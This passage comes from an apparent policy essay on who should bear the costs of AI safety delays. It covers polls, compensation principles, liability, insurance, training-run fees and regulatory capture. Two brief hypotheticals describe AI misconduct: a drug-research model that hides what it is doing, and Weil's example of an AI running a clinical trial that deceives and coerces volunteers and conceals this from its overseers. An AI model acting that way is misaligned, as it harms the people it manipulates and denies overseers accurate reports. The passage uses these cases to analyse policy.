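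If people followed their own interests as Bostrom describes them, the old would want faster AI development than the young. Some polls fit this. The Los Angeles Times reports more concern about the pace among people under 30 than among those over 60, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a similar pattern from December 2025. An earlier poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), found the opposite, with 91 per cent of baby boomers and 74 per cent of Generation Z preferring a measured pace. CBS News found that opinions didn't closely follow age. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests, since they also care about their grandchildren and disagree about how dangerous AI is. Still, the polls show little sign of old people demanding the speed that would supposedly benefit them.

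Opinion is more divided when the choice is between a pause and further benefits. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey in which the firm Public First put this choice to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, namely the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports support for continuing at between 30 and 40 per cent. If these governments chose a pause, about a third of their citizens would have to wait for benefits they would rather have now. The six countries have about 8 per cent of the world's people and hardly any of its poorest, whose interests are supposed to be among the main reasons for haste.

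## Who should pay, and by what means

A vote can settle how fast AI should progress, but it doesn't compensate the people who lose from the decision. Governments can shift some of their losses to others through taxes, damages and subsidies. Who ought to pay depends partly on who caused the danger and partly on who can afford it, and those may be different people.

### A six-month delay

Suppose that a company has finished a model that would speed up drug research, but its testers find that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. The government orders a six-month delay, which costs the company $5 billion in profit. New treatments reach patients six months late, giving 2 million Americans an extra 1 per cent chance of dying, so about 20,000 of them die. In return, the chance that AI kills everyone falls by 1 in 10,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

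If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the patients lose $200 billion. The country's 330 million people each gain safety worth $1,000, or $330 billion in total, so the delay is worth having. The company and the patients together are still $205 billion worse off.

A familiar principle holds that whoever creates a risk should pay to remove it, as a factory pays to clean up its own smoke. Under this principle, the company would repair the model at its own expense and absorb the $5 billion. It is less clear that the company owes the patients anything. It didn't make them ill, and if it had to pay them $200 billion, it would have been better off never working on medicine.

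Another principle is that the people who gain from safety should pay for it. They include the whole public, at about $621 each, and perhaps rival companies, which can sell to the delayed company's customers for six months. Government borrowing could pass part of the cost to later generations, who gain a great deal if humanity survives. But under this principle, people who have never used a chatbot would pay for protection from a danger that others created for profit.

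A government could instead charge those most able to pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*), so a large developer could bear a $5 billion loss far more easily than most patients could bear theirs. But a rich, careful company would then pay more than a reckless one with no money.

Finally, whoever decides to delay a model could compensate those who lose by it. This would make officials notice harms they usually ignore, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a drug. But a government that pays for every delay, and pays nothing when it approves a dangerous model, has a financial reason to approve it. If the government also reimbursed companies for lost profit, they would have less reason to build safe models.

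The principles conflict less if each loss is considered separately. The company should probably bear its own $5 billion loss, because compensating it would reward it for building something dangerous. The patients have a good claim to compensation from the public, since they bear a loss for everyone's safety, and the government can raise the money from those most able to pay.

### Could pay and do pay

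In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The six-month delay passes this test. If every American paid $621, the company and the patients could recover everything they lost, and each payer would still be $379 ahead.

But the test doesn't require anyone to collect the $621. If nobody does, the public keeps the whole gain and the patients keep the whole loss. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is unconvincing when the winners don't compensate the losers and unnecessary when they do, because then everyone is better off. Jones's and Bostrom's calculations also add up gains and losses across people, so a policy that produces a net gain in their models may still leave many people worse off.

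Even a willing government would find it difficult to compensate the patients harmed by a delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. Many of the people who will die because of a delay today are therefore not yet ill, and they will be hard to identify even afterwards. A government could compensate them only as a group, for example by paying for more research into the same diseases.

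People who lose from fast progress are easier to find. Amodei suggests wage insurance, which would pay workers the difference if they lose a job and have to take one that pays less. A worker who went from $80,000 a year to $60,000 would receive $20,000. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He also thinks AI companies should cover the rises in electricity prices that their data centres cause, which Anthropic has promised to do.

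### Who ends up with the bill

The company that pays a tax to the government may recover the money from its customers. How much it recovers depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. If a 1 per cent price rise increases supply by s per cent and reduces demand by d per cent, customers bear a share of the tax equal to

s/(s + d)

In the short run, the supply of AI chips is almost fixed, so the elasticity of supply, s, is close to 0 and developers pay nearly all of the tax. They already charge as much as they can while keeping all their chips in use, so a higher price would leave some idle. Over several years, developers can order fewer chips, which lets prices rise. If s is then 2 and the elasticity of demand, d, is 1, customers pay s/(s + d), or two thirds, of the tax.

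A rule that takes chips instead of money has a different effect. Suppose that every developer must move a tenth of the chips that serve customers to safety research. With d at 1, the price of AI services rises by about 11 per cent, and the developers earn as much as before from a tenth less work. The law applies to them, but their customers bear the cost. (If developers keep prices down and ration their services, customers bear it as tighter limits on use.)

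Who loses from a delay also depends on whether the rule covers every company. If only one company holds back a model, its customers can switch to a competitor, and its investors lose money. Investors lose less when all companies hold back, because customers have to make do with older models. Executives therefore have a selfish reason to prefer a law to acting alone, as well as the better reason that acting alone may achieve little.

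A rule can harm countries that had no vote on it. Kahn reports that the June export controls on Anthropic's models helped prompt a British review of how losing the best American models would affect the country's economy and security. Officials worried that even a short delay could lower productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Britain can afford to respond, with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, but most countries can't.

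### Damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Under negligence rules, the victim has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability suits AI better, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Under negligence rules a company can stop at the usual precautions, but strict liability gives it a reason to invent better ones.

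Ordinary damages can't cover harm that exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $965 billion can't lose more than that, whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $100 trillion. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. If the disaster kills everyone or destroys the courts, the company pays nothing.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would therefore make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 of them, causing $100,000 in damages each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive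 damages on top of the $100,000.

This $2 billion award is enough only if such a system is certain to cause a smaller accident and the company is certain to lose in court. If just one dangerous deployment in ten ends that way, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the cases in which the company pays nothing.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. He also thinks legislatures should set the rules in advance, because companies will change their behaviour only if they expect to pay.

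In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the liability scheme fails if catastrophe comes without warning shots (smaller accidents that reveal the danger). It also does little to restrain governments, or foreign developers with no assets in the country where the harm occurs. In the forum discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he conceded that companies might work hard to eliminate the warning shots while doing little to prevent the catastrophe. He would set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention also does most to prevent a catastrophe, but a jury would find it hard to judge which accidents those are.

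### Insurance up to a ceiling

If a company might not be able to pay damages, the law can require it to buy insurance first. Weil wants the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise the money itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. The insurer would charge for the risk from the first day, before any court case.

But a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). By comparison, Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion of direct health-related losses in the United States alone, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). If the law required $1 trillion of cover, no insurer could provide it, so the requirement would effectively ban almost every developer.

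Trout, who works for a company specialising in AI insurance, thinks insurance helps mainly because insurers can act before an accident. They can inspect a developer, refuse to cover it, or charge it less for safer practices. He doubts that simply making more money available would change much. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because the race for customers matters more to them.

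His preferred law would cover only catastrophes and would push the largest developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as American nuclear operators have done. When one member's accident costs the others money, members have a reason to inspect one another and fund safety research together. A mutual could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive because the whole sum has to be set aside in advance, and they provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover for cyberattacks.

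None of these arrangements puts a price on extinction. If everyone died, nobody would be left to make a claim, so insurers could promise any sum and competition would push the premium for that risk towards zero. Trout responds that measures against smaller catastrophes should also make extinction less likely. That may be true of better monitoring, but the argument, like Weil's damages, relies on the small disasters resembling the large one.

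Insurers can also make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage afterwards. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of September 2001 caused about $56 billion in direct losses of life and property, and about $150 billion in total losses. Insurers then stopped covering terrorism in many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the terms of their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major construction projects until the government stepped in.

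American law requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability. Each operator insures its own reactors, all operators share the next layer of costs, and beyond roughly $16 billion they owe nothing unless Congress changes the law. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) sees the clear responsibility and compulsory insurance as a useful precedent for AI. Weil rejects a limit for AI developers, arguing that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but no one can write such rules for advanced AI, so developers should be liable for even the largest losses.

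### A fee for each training run

A tax on risk makes the developer pay before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on a victim surviving to sue or on the developer being able to pay damages. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the run's size and how dangerous experts think it is.

Developers know most about their own models but would gain by understating the danger. Trout would therefore survey many independent experts as well, and ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Respondents would also predict what others will say, and earn a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 10 per cent of the experts to put a risk above 1 per cent, and 30 per cent do so, those 30 per cent earn the bonus. People who hold an opinion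 tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so honest answers are the most likely to beat the prediction. The bonus therefore encourages experts to say what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong.

Weil doubts that anyone can measure the danger of an AI company's particular action well enough to tax it. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but two training runs of the same size may differ enormously in risk. He prefers to impose liability after an accident, when a jury can at least see how the system failed. Trout replies that a damages award years later is too confusing a signal, and that companies may consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

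Another problem with the tax is that an accurate fee for extinction risk would be too large to pay. If each life is valued at $10 million, the fee for a training run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would be $3.3 trillion, counting only Americans. That is more than three times what investors thought Anthropic was worth in May. A $1 billion fee would be accurate if the risk were about 1 in 3.3 million, which is far below what many researchers believe it is.

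A fee below the full price can still give a developer a reason to reduce the risk. If the government charged a thousandth of the full price, the developer would owe $3.3 billion and could save half of that by halving the risk. But a company that expected to earn $50 billion from the model would pay the fee and go ahead. If officials believe the risk is anywhere near 1 in 1,000, they need a rule that can stop the training run as well as a fee.

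A tax on danger could also stop useful models, including the one for drug research, because the developer wouldn't receive the full value of the lives the model saved. Weil would still make developers pay for the risk, but would separately subsidise the benefit with grants, tax credits or prizes.

### Safety research at public expense

Safety research is what economists call a public good. Once one company publishes a way to detect deception in a model, its rivals can use it for free, so each company does less of this research than would be best for all of them. Weil acknowledges that liability doesn't solve this, and recommends prizes and public subsidies alongside it.

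Trout would spend the income from his fee on research that developers also choose to fund. The government would top up their contributions using a formula called quadratic funding, which adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the sum to get the project's budget. If four developers each give $1 million, the budget is $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula favours work that several companies find useful, but companies could exploit it by agreeing to support one another's projects.

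IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. CAISI could then hire more experts and help pay for the compute that companies' alignment teams use. A developer might spend more than $84 million on compute in a day or two, so the money would pay for expertise and testing but not for research on the scale of the companies' own.

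Public money can fund research whether or not anyone could be sued after a disaster, but it doesn't change the developer's incentives. A company that keeps the profits from taking a risk, and can't pay for the worst outcome, may ignore a free safety method if using it would delay a release.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump who now helps lead the president's science and technology council, has accused Anthropic of this for over a year. In October 2025 he described its strategy as capture "based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge after Amodei's essay of November 2026, arguing that the proposed rules carry fixed costs that large laboratories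 can absorb but makers of small custom models can't.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year. Kahn puts Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of about $65 billion, so Anthropic would pay 0.03 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 20 per cent.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative website, adds that liability would be fairer because its cost rises with the harm a product does. It also points out that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, and that some of Anthropic's early investors fund the groups calling for regulation. A government should consider this conflict of interest when it chooses its auditors. But the conflict doesn't show that the danger is invented, and an interested party can still propose a good rule.

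Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the laws it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. With such an exemption, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. But Axios reports that safety advocates say small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. A government can't fully satisfy both concerns, because each exemption that helps a start-up also leaves some models unchecked.

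The exemptions also have to keep up with the technology. The safety bill that Anthropic circulated in October covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). OpenAI passed that level with GPT-4, released in 2023, and ordinary start-ups will pass it too as chips get cheaper. Sacks is right about this, but the threshold can simply be raised as the leading companies' training runs grow.

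A pause at the frontier affects competition differently from an audit. Townhall says that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a six-month pause applied only to the leaders, Meta could catch up. The leaders would gain only if followers also had to stop at the same level, since nobody could then overtake them.

Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains can follow food safety rules more easily than small restaurants can, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is too reassuring, because AI has only a handful of leading companies and losing two of them would matter. But the industry is concentrated mainly because chips are expensive, and removing the audits wouldn't lower their price.

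Sacks proposes instead that the companies slow down without new laws. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field by so much that they need nobody's permission, and that the fear of lawsuits already makes them careful. He advised them "to agree not to build" superintelligence but mocked the idea that they need an exemption from competition law, even though such an agreement might well break that law. And as Weil shows, ordinary product liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's stricter liability rules begin on 9 December 2026, but these too compensate people for harm that has already happened.

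A government that took both sides seriously could pay for audits with a levy on the largest training runs. The leading companies would then bear the fixed costs, small companies would still face inspection if their models were dangerous, and no auditor would be paid directly by the company it was auditing.

### Making the delay cost less

Some of the loss from a delay is avoidable. Under IFP's version of pacing, some of the chips and staff taken off risky research could go to specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The AI Futures Project wants a minimum share of compute reserved for customers, which would also maintain companies' income. In the six-month example, drug researchers would get more time on current models and perhaps better specialised ones. How much of the loss this would recover depends on what the delayed model can do that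 these models can't.

The company could also let a few drug laboratories use the new model under supervision. Trout and colleagues describe a precedent in which Anthropic gave companies that run critical infrastructure early access to its Mythos model, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Limited access works when the danger comes from what the public might do with a model. It would be a poor idea for a model that hides what it is doing, unless the laboratories could contain it as well as its developer does.

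Amodei worries that regulators set up for slower research will hold up the medicines that AI discovers. He wants them to decide now what evidence they would need before replacing some animal tests with AI predictions, or some of the people in a trial's comparison group with simulated patients. If approval takes seven and a half years, shortening it by one fifteenth would make up for the six-month delay. Faster approval would also help people who are ill now by speeding up drugs already in trials.

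But a government could speed up approval without delaying any model, so patients would still get the new treatments six months later than they could have. Faster approval also carries risks. Amodei would like wider use of surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that a drug is working, such as a change in a blood test. In the late 1980s doctors gave heart patients two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, but a trial then found that patients taking them were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo.

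The delay and the risks would affect people in many countries, so a fair settlement would have to be international. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, approve medicines jointly and help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. It would keep chips from its adversaries and put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage, to persuade more to join. That may be good strategy, but people in a poor country that stayed out would face the same delay and risk as everyone else, with a weaker claim on the medicines.
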